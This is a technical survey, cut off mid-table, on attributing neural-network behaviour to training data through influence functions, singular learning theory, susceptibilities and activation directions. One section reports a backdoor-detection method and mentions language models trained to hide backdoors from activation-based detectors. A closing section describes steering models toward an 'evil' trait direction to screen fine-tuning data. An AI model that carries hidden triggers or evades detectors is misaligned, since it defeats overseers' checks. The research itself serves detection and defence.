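Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic difficulty in Pythia 1B. To study how the model matches brackets, they sampled the parameters of one attention head or MLP layer at a time. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss. In that case, the Bayesian influence function would reduce to a plain gradient product divided by $\gamma$, plus sampling noise.

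They also measured how much the singular shape of the loss matters close to the checkpoint. When they displaced weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average rise in loss matched a purely quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. This weakens the argument that sampling is useful because it captures more than curvature, at least in the region where the model still makes the same predictions. However, the coefficients estimated from wide-ranging draws partly tracked the development of the model's internal record of how far back the last unmatched bracket was, which none of the local measurements did. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and it tested learning coefficients, not influence scores.

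There is also no established way to choose the settings. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues got stable scores over a wide range of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as long as the recorded losses settled down, but on language models the scores were sensitive to both. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that the estimated learning coefficient of the same network changed systematically with $\gamma$. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling to measure how network components respond to changes in the data, still relied on trying many settings and inspecting the recorded losses. The local posterior also differs between checkpoints, so Luo and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute size of scores across them.

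### A use that doesn't depend on retraining

Correlated losses can be informative even if they predict retraining poorly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses them to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker. The method compares a new input with a small set of trusted examples. If the model produces its answer by the usual mechanism, small random changes to the parameters should similarly affect the loss on the new input and on some trusted examples. If a trigger produces the answer, the losses should vary more independently.

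Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on language models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that inspect activations. These results support the idea that correlated losses reflect shared internal mechanisms. But a low correlation doesn't identify the unusual mechanism or the training data behind it.

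### Bayesian learning and real training

Even a perfect sampler would describe Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Kreer and colleagues expect their scores to predict the effects of retraining only to the extent that the results of gradient descent resemble draws from a posterior. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. Removing "dog" from the training data changed the losses on other items much as the Bayesian scores predicted, including when influence changed sign during training. This result directly supports the Bayesian scores, but the network was simple enough to analyse by hand.

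*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) addresses the randomness of real training. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the data differ. The paper therefore defines an example's influence as the change in the distribution of results across training runs when that example is removed. One can measure this change by comparing the two distributions' averages or variances, or by computing the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

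These measures can select different examples. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a neighbouring point shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance between runs without changing the average much, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

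This view also changes how to interpret tests that retrain a model without a single example. Chance differences between runs usually hide the effect of removing that example, so a low correlation between predicted and measured effects may be weak evidence against the attribution method unless the test averages over many runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that classical influence functions can be derived from weaker assumptions than usual. They differentiate the final parameters of a training run with respect to an example's weight, through every step of gradient descent. If the run converges to a local minimum, which needn't be unique, and some technical conditions hold, the result approaches the classical formula with flat directions left out of the inverse Hessian, plus a remainder that lies in those flat directions. In a small regression network, the two calculations reached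 a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the remainder hardly affected the predictions.

So a Hessian without an inverse isn't always a problem. In the network $abx$, no example has a gradient along the curve of equally good settings, so one can ignore that direction. But the proof only covers the influence of examples that have no gradient in directions without curvature. This excludes the quartic case, where an example can have one.

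*MathaMAGICal* (2026) removes the randomness from training by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the model's output depends only on the weights of the examples. It can then compute influence exactly for a single run, provided that training responds smoothly to small changes. The result applies to the model from that run, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict what would happen across many models.

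Kreer and colleagues describe the Bayesian influence function as a special case of the distributional approach, one that predicts the change in an average. However, the average is over networks near one checkpoint, and separate training runs can end much further apart. For example, Manir and Rupa trained five networks with different random seeds, and one never learned modular addition. Sampling around one of the other four wouldn't show whether removing a training example makes this failure more common.

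## When during training does an example matter?

An influence score describes one checkpoint and can be wrong for another. In the small network that learns the properties of animals and plants, the example "dog" first helps the network learn "sparrow" and later hinders it. Tracing an ability to its data therefore means finding out which examples mattered and when. Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect such reversals, because it describes learning as a series of stages.

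### Stages as shifts of the posterior

Suppose two regions of parameter space both contain good solutions. The solution in one region is simple but has a slightly higher loss, and the solution in the other is more complex and more accurate. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a region $W$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, where

$$F_n(W) \approx n L_W + \lambda_W \log n.$$

$L_W$ is the lowest average loss in the region, and $\lambda_W$ is the local learning coefficient there. The penalty for poor fit grows in proportion to $n$, but the penalty for complexity grows only with $\log n$. The simple region can therefore have nearly all the probability at first and lose it as data accumulate.

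This shift can be abrupt. Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 20 higher (both numbers are invented). After 10,000 examples, its better fit adds 100 to its log probability relative to the simple region, but its complexity subtracts $20 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 184$, so the simple region dominates. The two terms balance at about 19,800 examples. Around that point, the simple region's share of the probability falls from 99% to 1% within about 1,000 examples.

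Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such shifts in real training runs by estimating the local learning coefficient at many checkpoints. The coefficient should hold steady while the posterior stays in one region and change as it moves to another. They therefore placed the boundaries between stages at plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops changing. For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers, this gave five stages:

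| Stage | Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Bigram frequencies |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens, and the use of token positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and better use of context |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No notable change found |

During the second stage, the heads that later formed the copying circuit began to write to and read from the same directions, before any sign of the circuit appeared in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

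A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and predict the average answer. From then until about step 40,000, it learned to use them. In the next two stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in its normalization layers fell to zero.

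Researchers can find the plateaus without knowing the final circuit, whereas the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking require that knowledge. Hoogland and colleagues also found similar stages with other random seeds, and statistics based on the Hessian did not show clear boundaries in the second transformer. But they looked for new abilities after drawing the boundaries, and a search through enough measures will turn up some matches. The simple trade-off between fit and complexity also doesn't explain why the estimated coefficient fell during the language model's third stage. A move between two solutions with equal loss could lower it, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

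### How a shift changes influence

Lee and colleagues derive what such a shift would do to the Bayesian influence function, the negative covariance between two losses over the posterior. Call the two regions phases $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average loss on example $i$ in $U$ minus its average loss in $V$. The overall average lies between the two, so the average in $U$ differs from it by $(1-\pi)\Delta_i$ and the average in $V$ by $-\pi\Delta_i$. The covariance between the phase averages of examples $i$ and $j$ is then

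$$\pi(1-\pi)^2\Delta_i\Delta_j + (1-\pi)\pi^2\Delta_i\Delta_j = \pi(1-\pi)\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

By the law of total covariance, the full covariance is this term plus the average covariance within the phases:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \pi\,\text{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j) + (1-\pi)\,\text{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

Suppose the covariance within each phase is 0.05, and the phases differ by 1 in their loss on the training example and by −0.8 in their loss on the query. When the phases are equally likely, the total covariance is $0.05 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = -0.15$. When one phase has 99% of the probability, it is $0.05 - 0.0099 \times 0.8$, or about 0.04. The training example is therefore helpful before and after the shift but harmful in the middle of it. The total is negative whenever the less likely phase has more than about 7% of the probability. For the earlier shift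 at 19,800 examples, this period would last only about 600 examples.

The extra term is largest when the phases are equally likely and for examples on which the phases differ most. A peak in influence could therefore be used to detect a transition and to identify the data that characterize it. A longer-lasting change of sign is also possible if the covariance within $V$ differs from that within $U$.

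However, sampling may miss the extra term. If the other phase is far from the checkpoint, samples from the local posterior never reach it, so the estimate includes only the influence within one phase. A measured peak could then have a different cause from the one in the derivation.

### Animals and plants

The network that Lee and colleagues used to test these predictions learns to match eight items, such as "dog", "cat", "sparrow" and "pine", with 15 properties. It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Each distinction strengthens along an S-shaped curve and reaches half its final strength at time

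$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\Big(\frac{s}{g_0} - 1\Big),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the distinction in the data, $g_0$ is its small initial strength in the network, and $\tau$ is a time constant set by the learning rate. A distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

Until the network can tell two items apart, training on one also changes its predictions for the other. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, extra weight on "dog" improves its predictions for "sparrow" and worsens those for "pine". Once it begins to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on "dog" worsens its predictions for "sparrow" too. Harmful influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the items split.

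A formula derived for this network gives curves similar to those from the Bayesian scores and from retraining without "dog". Lee and colleagues show the Bayesian scores for the sampler settings that best matched retraining, which slightly overstates the agreement. Scores from classical influence functions with damping also changed over time, so the effect isn't specific to the Bayesian method. The formula comes from the equations of gradient descent and doesn't involve a posterior. The experiment is good evidence that influence changes with each stage, but it doesn't show that a shift between phases causes the change.

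Lee and colleagues also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt the learning of "cat" most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier. These times matched the peaks in the scores. They measured the change in loss only during the 100 epochs without "dog", so the results show immediate effects but not whether the finished network would differ.

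### Induction patterns and delimiters in Pythia

Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes and averaged the influence between classes at successive checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia language model. One class consists of induction tokens, which complete a pair that appeared earlier in the context. Their influence on each other began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined.

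Lee and colleagues take step 128 as the start of learning induction, but that seems too early for induction heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that these heads emerge at similar token counts in models of all sizes, which for Pythia means about steps 950 to 2,400. Belrose and colleagues found that at step 128 the model is close to predicting bigram frequencies. Many token pairs that recur within a passage are also common in text generally, so the losses on them could rise and fall together before the model can copy from earlier in the passage.

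Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up experiment. They trained their own copy of the model, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared a token, so familiar token pairs could not raise the influence between them. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the induction heads' scores began to rise, while the influence between the first halves, where there was nothing to copy, stayed low. These results tie the change in influence much more closely to copying.

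The estimated influence between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, changed sign during training. Very early on, training on one was estimated to help the model predict the other, probably because the model was still learning where punctuation of any kind belongs. The influence soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. When Lee and colleagues separated the types of bracket, the influence between opening and closing curly brackets became helpful later in training. The same happened for square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. Lee and colleagues did not test these predictions by retraining Pythia with altered delimiters.

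### Giving the same data extra weight at different times

They did run a retraining test for induction. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. The runs differed only in when the window came, and all had the same initial parameters and data order.

Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows, starting at step 0 or 1,000, delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight in a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference. In windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000, the induction score rose sharply while the extra weight was applied, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

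The influence scores from the unaltered run fit this pattern. Influence between induction tokens became more helpful slowly during the first 2,000 steps and much faster afterwards. A developer could in principle use such scores to decide when to introduce certain data. However, the experiment had only one run per window, and results of this kind can vary widely between random seeds.

Another experiment complicates the conclusion that early emphasis does harm. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same kind of small transformer, but changed the weight of tokens closely tied to the induction circuit, mostly repeated pairs, and kept the new token weights in place from the start of training. They trained four models per setting. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner and score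 higher. Models trained with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while ordinary models usually had one.

So extra weight in the first 1,500 steps doesn't prevent induction heads from forming if the extra weight continues afterward. Perhaps the later emphasis makes up for the early damage, or perhaps the damage comes from ending the emphasis abruptly, before the model can use what it has begun to learn. The two studies also chose their tokens differently. Comparing a run that has extra weight from the start with one that has it only from step 4,000 onward would show whether the early emphasis does any harm.

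### Where influential texts are found and when they are used

The ranking of texts for induction heads seems to contradict all of this. Chen and colleagues divided the period in which the heads form into intervals of 100 steps and found influential texts spread evenly across it. They then replaced the influential texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the smallest model's training with influential texts from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. Texts from all three intervals strengthened the induction head more than random replacements did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation and that no special batch of data triggers it.

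But this experiment varied where the texts came from, and the model still trained on all of them between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Lee and colleagues varied when the model trained with the emphasis, so both results can be true. A file of repeated tags from step 1,950 may work as well at step 1,450 as one from step 1,050, and either might be useless or harmful at step 100. If the training data are well shuffled, repetitive files arrive at a steady rate, so we would expect a uniform spread even if the model can learn from them only at certain times.

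The ranking by Chen and colleagues covers only the period in which the head forms, so it can't show whether texts from the first few hundred steps helped, hindered or made no difference. In another experiment, they varied the timing by adding influential texts to the smallest model's training either all at once after step 900 or spread over steps 900 to 1,400. Real texts consistently worked better spread out. Synthetic texts did too in small amounts, but large amounts worked better all at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that a burst of unusual data disrupts training. At about 1,000 texts per step, adding 100,000 at once fills nearly 100 steps with little else. However, spreading the texts out also moves many of them closer to step 1,200, when the head's score begins to rise sharply, which could account for some of the benefit.

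### Adding up scores over a training run

Several attribution methods, including TracIn, add up an example's contributions over training. Lee and colleagues point out that these contributions can cancel if the example helps in one stage and harms in another. "Dog" could get a total score near zero for "sparrow" even though it had a strong effect in both stages. Yeh and colleagues studied a different kind of cancellation, which occurs between examples.

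A total near zero may still correctly describe how the finished model would change without the example. It is misleading only as an account of how the model developed. Keeping the example's contributions at different points in training separate avoids this problem, and Eichin and colleagues do this by dividing a training run into steps.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one particular step. If the model trains on $z$ at step $s$, leaving it out there changes the final loss on a query by about

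$$\eta_s\,\nabla \ell_{\text{query}}(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final model, and $\eta_k$ and $H_k$ are the learning rate and Hessian at step $k$. The product describes what later training does to the change. In a direction with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step leaves 80% of it, so about 11% remains after ten steps and 1% after twenty. In a flat direction, the change persists to the end.

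For a small handwritten-digit classifier, these estimates had a high rank correlation with the measured effects of leaving out single images, while classical influence functions had a very weak one. The classical functions give an image the same score whether it is left out of only the last epoch or every epoch.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the usual corpus. Data from a brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model's average loss. Influence then dropped, before rising gradually towards the end. Their explanation is that the model can learn the same things from similar texts later in training, which makes an earlier text less important. The very first texts are an exception because they cause such large updates.

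They tested this by choosing training batches whose gradients resembled those of validation text. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout training. This result is about average loss, and the best time to supply data for a particular circuit may be different. For example, an induction head that forms in the middle of training could depend on data from a period that has little influence on average loss.

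### What the theory assumes about gradient descent

The account of stages, like the Bayesian influence function, relies on gradient descent behaving roughly like Bayesian learning, here when it moves from one solution to another. Wang and Murfet state this as a hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues call it the main theoretical gap in their work. There is some evidence for it in small autoencoders. Hoogland and colleagues cite a study in which both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved abruptly from one solution to another, with matching changes in the estimated learning coefficient.

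The assumption is hardest to defend for questions of timing. A posterior depends on which examples a model has seen and how much each one counts, but not on their order. Yet whether the small transformer developed stable induction heads depended on when the extra weight was applied. Lee and colleagues account for order by giving each checkpoint its own local posterior, which depends on the path gradient descent took. Their scores then describe how sensitive the model is at each point on that path, but the theory of phases doesn't determine the path.

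Wang and colleagues' method follows the updates directly, so it needs no posterior, but its formula is for plain gradient descent, not optimizers such as AdamW. Calculating both kinds of score for the runs with shifted windows would show whether the Bayesian scores predict anything about timing that the update-based scores do not.

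## Which data does each part of a network respond to?

Chen and colleagues needed a formula for what an induction head does before they could rank training texts by their influence on it. Researchers have no such formula for most parts of a network. A susceptibility measures how much a property of one component responds to a small change in the data. The same property can be used for every component, so researchers can tabulate every component's response to many kinds of data and look for groups.

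### How much a component matters on chosen data

The property comes from the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted it in two ways. They let only the parameters of one component $C$ vary, with the rest of the network frozen, and they measured the loss on any dataset $q'$ they chose:

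$$\hat\lambda(C,q') = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_C[L_{q'}(\theta)] - L_{q'}(\theta^*)\big).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the checkpoint, and $\mathbb{E}_C$ averages over the local posterior for that dataset with only $C$'s parameters free. The coefficients of the parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For example, the two-parameter network $abx$ has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does each parameter when the other is frozen, because the frozen parameter can't compensate for changes in the free one.

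Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 attention heads of the small two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. A clustering algorithm sorted the heads by how their coefficients changed during training, and the clusters matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many common sequences of three or four tokens had higher coefficients than induction and bracket-matching heads, as one would expect if a copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

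The model's two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary training text, but on source code one head's was clearly higher. Ablating that head did the most damage to repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. So that head probably matters more for code, but this doesn't prove that code in the training data caused the difference. Retraining the model without code would test that.

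The coefficients also helped Wang and colleagues find a circuit that nobody had described. The coefficients of several first-layer heads, measured on the simple sequences generated by a one-layer model, began to fall during the third stage. The researchers suspected that these heads had started to support the second layer. They patched activations along the connection to one second-layer head and found that, from about the expected time, it depended on the first-layer heads to match nested brackets.

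### From a change in the data to a response

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a component responds when the data change. They mix a small fraction $h$ of another dataset $q'$ into the training distribution $q$:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'.$$

The property they follow is the extra loss $\phi_C(\theta) = L_q(\theta) - L_q(\theta^*)$, again with everything outside $C$ frozen. Its average is the refined coefficient divided by $n\beta$. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes:

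$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L_{q'} - L_q\big).$$

The covariance comes from the same differentiation as the Bayesian influence function, which is the special case where $\phi$ is the loss on a query and the change adds weight to a single example.

Replacing $L_{q'}$ with the loss on one token in its context gives a susceptibility for that token. The average of these values over a dataset should be proportional to the susceptibility for the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this across heads and datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between the two.

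Suppose some changes to a head raise the average loss. If the changes raise the loss on "sat" even more, the susceptibility for "sat" is negative, and Baker and colleagues infer that the head helps predict "sat". If the changes lower the loss on "sat", the susceptibility is positive, and they infer that the head suppresses "sat". However, because the formula subtracts the average loss, a token whose loss doesn't change also gets a positive value. A small positive value may therefore only mean that the head matters less for that token than for most.

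### Finding groups in the table

The numbers in this table are invented, to illustrate the method.

| Component | Word starts | Word ends | Repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| Head C | −6 | 2 | 4 |
| Head D | −6 | 2 | 4 |

Principal component analysis splits such a table into a sum of patterns:

$$\chi = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

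Each $u_\alpha$ assigns a weight to every component, each $v_\alpha$ assigns one to every kind of data, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is the pattern's strength. The strongest pattern here is $(-6, 3, 3)$ for every head and accounts for 96% of the variance. The other pattern adds $(0, 1, -1)$ for A and B and subtracts it for C and D. It accounts for only 4% but separates the heads into two groups, with A and B more helpful on repeated pairs.

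Baker and colleagues found something similar in the 16-head model. Each column of their table represented a single token in context, and they took 20,000 tokens from each of several collections, such as legal opinions, emails and code. They analysed the two layers separately. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated the starts of words from their ends.

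The second pattern explained just 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token from all the other heads. Baker and colleagues count all five as the induction circuit. The tokens that distinguished the two groups were mostly repeated pairs and word ends. The same grouping appeared in three more models trained with different random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small percentages.

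The strongest pattern may come partly from the estimator. To compute the covariance, Baker and colleagues average one of its factors over draws in which all parameters vary, not just the head's. This adds the same token-dependent quantity, multiplied by a constant for each head, to every head's values, so the estimator itself produces some of the similarity between heads.

The grouping agrees with the roles that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had assigned using attention patterns and ablation. A third pattern included three known bracket-matching heads, though less clearly. For single tokens, however, susceptibility had a negligible correlation with the change in loss after ablation in the two heads and two text collections that Baker and colleagues compared. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but sampling noise could also lower the correlation, since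 each value comes from 400 draws that aren't independent.

The analysis grouped the heads without predefined token classes. Baker and colleagues then interpreted the patterns using six classes, including word starts, spaces and closing brackets. So the classes can't have produced the groups, but they limit which explanations a researcher will notice.

### Following the responses through training

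In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They described each token by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and mapped the tokens with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar points close together. Around step 900, tokens of different classes were mixed along a thin band. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as induction heads formed, the band thickened and repeated pairs moved to one side. For these tokens, the share of variance along the second pattern rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

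The map also showed a structure that the researchers hadn't been looking for. Spaces that followed other spaces formed a separate "fin", ordered by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the model learns to count spaces, but the researchers did not find the mechanism. Maps for four random seeds looked similar. However, UMAP can distort distances, and the fin probably also depends on the tokenizer, which often treats spaces as separate tokens.

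Wang and Murfet later tested the fin by retraining on altered text. They collapsed runs of spaces in the training text, and the fin largely broke up. They also replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared for brackets. These results link the fins to particular patterns in the data much better than the original map could. The second result is somewhat weaker because they mapped that model on the altered text, so the new fin may partly reflect the text used for the map.

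### Larger models and unlabelled data

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for groups of tokens without using predefined classes. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, removed the pattern shared by all heads, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. An algorithm then searched for groups whose tokens had many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

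Gordon and colleagues found 510 interpretable clusters. Some depend on context as well as on the token itself, so full stops in decimal numbers and full stops that end a statement fall into different clusters. Gordon and colleagues argue that the clusters form because tokens get similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons. Half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This is encouraging because the two methods use different information, but the other half remain unconfirmed. The clusters were found in the smallest model and remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though a fresh search of the larger models might find others.

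Cost isn't a fundamental obstacle at this size, since Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to measure all 384 heads at one checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. It is less clear whether the measurements still identify what each component does. Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia 1B, then compared the local shape of the loss with ablation effects for 144 heads and MLP layers. Their main measure was how quickly the model's predictions change when a component's parameters move slightly. Changes in this measure between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in ablation effects.

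Most of the agreement came from a trend shared across the model. Two other measures of local shape did carry information about particular components. Ji and colleagues didn't test susceptibilities, but these depend on the same local shape, so the shared trend could affect them too.

### The loss kernel

A map of the data doesn't need components at all. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compute the covariance of the losses on every pair of inputs over the local posterior:

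$$K(z,z') = \text{Cov}\big(\ell(z;\theta),\,\ell(z';\theta)\big).$$

This covariance is the Bayesian influence function with its sign reversed, but here neither input has to come from the training data. Adam and colleagues convert the covariances to correlations and place inputs close together if their losses rise and fall together, on the idea that such inputs rely on the same parameters. If two tasks use separate parameters and the loss splits into a part for each, the covariance of their losses should be zero.

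Adam and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97, with different tokens for each task. The map separated the two tasks, and covariances between them were close to zero. Divisions with a numerator of zero formed a small cluster of their own. The result fits the theory, but they did not confirm that the network used separate mechanisms.

The map of 10,000 photographs made using the image classifier Inception-v1 resembled WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Animals were separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and the broad divisions appeared earlier in training than the finer ones. Some of this structure may come directly from the labels, since any change that makes two dog breeds harder to tell apart will tend to raise the loss on both. The map also can't show which training images led the network to learn a distinction or which layers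 compute that distinction.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet reverse the question and look for the change in the data that would produce a desired change inside the network. They call this patterning. If $\Delta h$ lists small changes in the weights of the data and $\Delta\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the components, then

$$\Delta\mu \approx \chi\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta h = \chi^{+}\Delta\mu, \qquad \chi^{+} = \sum_{\sigma_\alpha>0} \frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\, v_\alpha u_\alpha^\top.$$

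The matrix $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target. To raise the values of heads A and B by 1 and lower those of C and D by 1 in the invented table, we would raise the weight of word ends by 0.5 and lower that of repeated pairs by 0.5. For head A, this gives $4 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. No reweighting could change A without changing B equally, because their rows are identical. The pseudoinverse also divides by $\sigma_\alpha$, so weak patterns require large changes in the data, and errors in measuring them grow.

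Wang and Murfet used each token's score on the second pattern to choose which tokens to reweight in their induction experiment. The retraining confirmed that these tokens matter, but Şahin and colleagues also suppressed induction heads simply by excluding repeated pairs from the loss. Wang and Murfet didn't compare their selection with a simple search for repeated pairs, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the susceptibilities helped. Calculating them took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

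The second experiment is a better test because the right data are much harder to guess. Transformers were trained to judge whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())()" is. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the parentheses. Testing it on the omitted sequences showed which method it had learned.

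Both methods fit the training data perfectly, so by the theory the posterior should favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training sequences affected the coefficients of three models that checked nesting and three that counted. The sequences that most raised the coefficient for nesting were often correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. The sequences selected to raise the coefficient for counting had nearly equal numbers of both parentheses. Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type, used them to replace some of the incorrect sequences in the training data, and trained 100 models on each dataset:

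| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 50% |

With the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. In measurements on the earlier models, the coefficient rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting, which confirmed the intended cause. The "almost equal" sequences also had the intended effect on what the models learned, but they didn't raise the coefficient for counting as they were supposed to. The coefficient fell for both methods, and fell more for nesting.

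The second result still supports the theory that models tend to learn the method with the lower coefficient, but it is evidence against using the table to predict how the coefficients will change. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation. They removed 37% of the original incorrect sequences for the first dataset and 67% for the second, while a susceptibility describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. Making several smaller changes and measuring susceptibilities again after each one might give better predictions, but it would require more computation.

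## Can activation directions predict what fine-tuning data will teach?

Wang and Murfet started from a structure they wanted and looked for data that would produce it. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually already have the data and want to know before training whether it will also teach something unwanted, such as flattering users or giving harmful advice. One approach is to find a direction in the model's activations that represents the unwanted trait, then measure how far the activations on the new data lie along it.

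### Extracting a trait direction

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their recipe needs only a description of the trait. For "evil", it works like this:

1. Write pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the model to be evil and the other telling it to be harmless.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions.
3. Have a second language model score every answer for evil and for coherence, and keep only coherent answers that follow their instruction.
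4. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of the evil answers, and do the same for the harmless ones.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

The direction is a difference of class means, so it depends on the harmless answers as much as the evil ones. To check whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text and see whether the text becomes more evil.

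*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits whose directions the standard procedure could not extract, although a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. A trait can also have more than one direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), three ways of eliciting evil text from the same model (character descriptions, dialogues and stories) gave three directions. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, yet all three made the model's text more evil. A score along "the evil direction" therefore depends on how the researcher elicited evil text.

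### Projection difference

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt $p$ and a response $y$ for the model to imitate. Let $y'$ be the response that the model itself gives to $p$ before fine-tuning, and let $a(p,y)$ be the average activations over a response. The projection difference is

$$v^\top\big[a(p,y) - a(p,y')\big].$$

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the average activation is (4, 5) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The table shows $v$ applied to two invented training examples.

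| Prompt | Training response | Model's own response | Training response along $v$ | Own response along $v$ | Projection difference |
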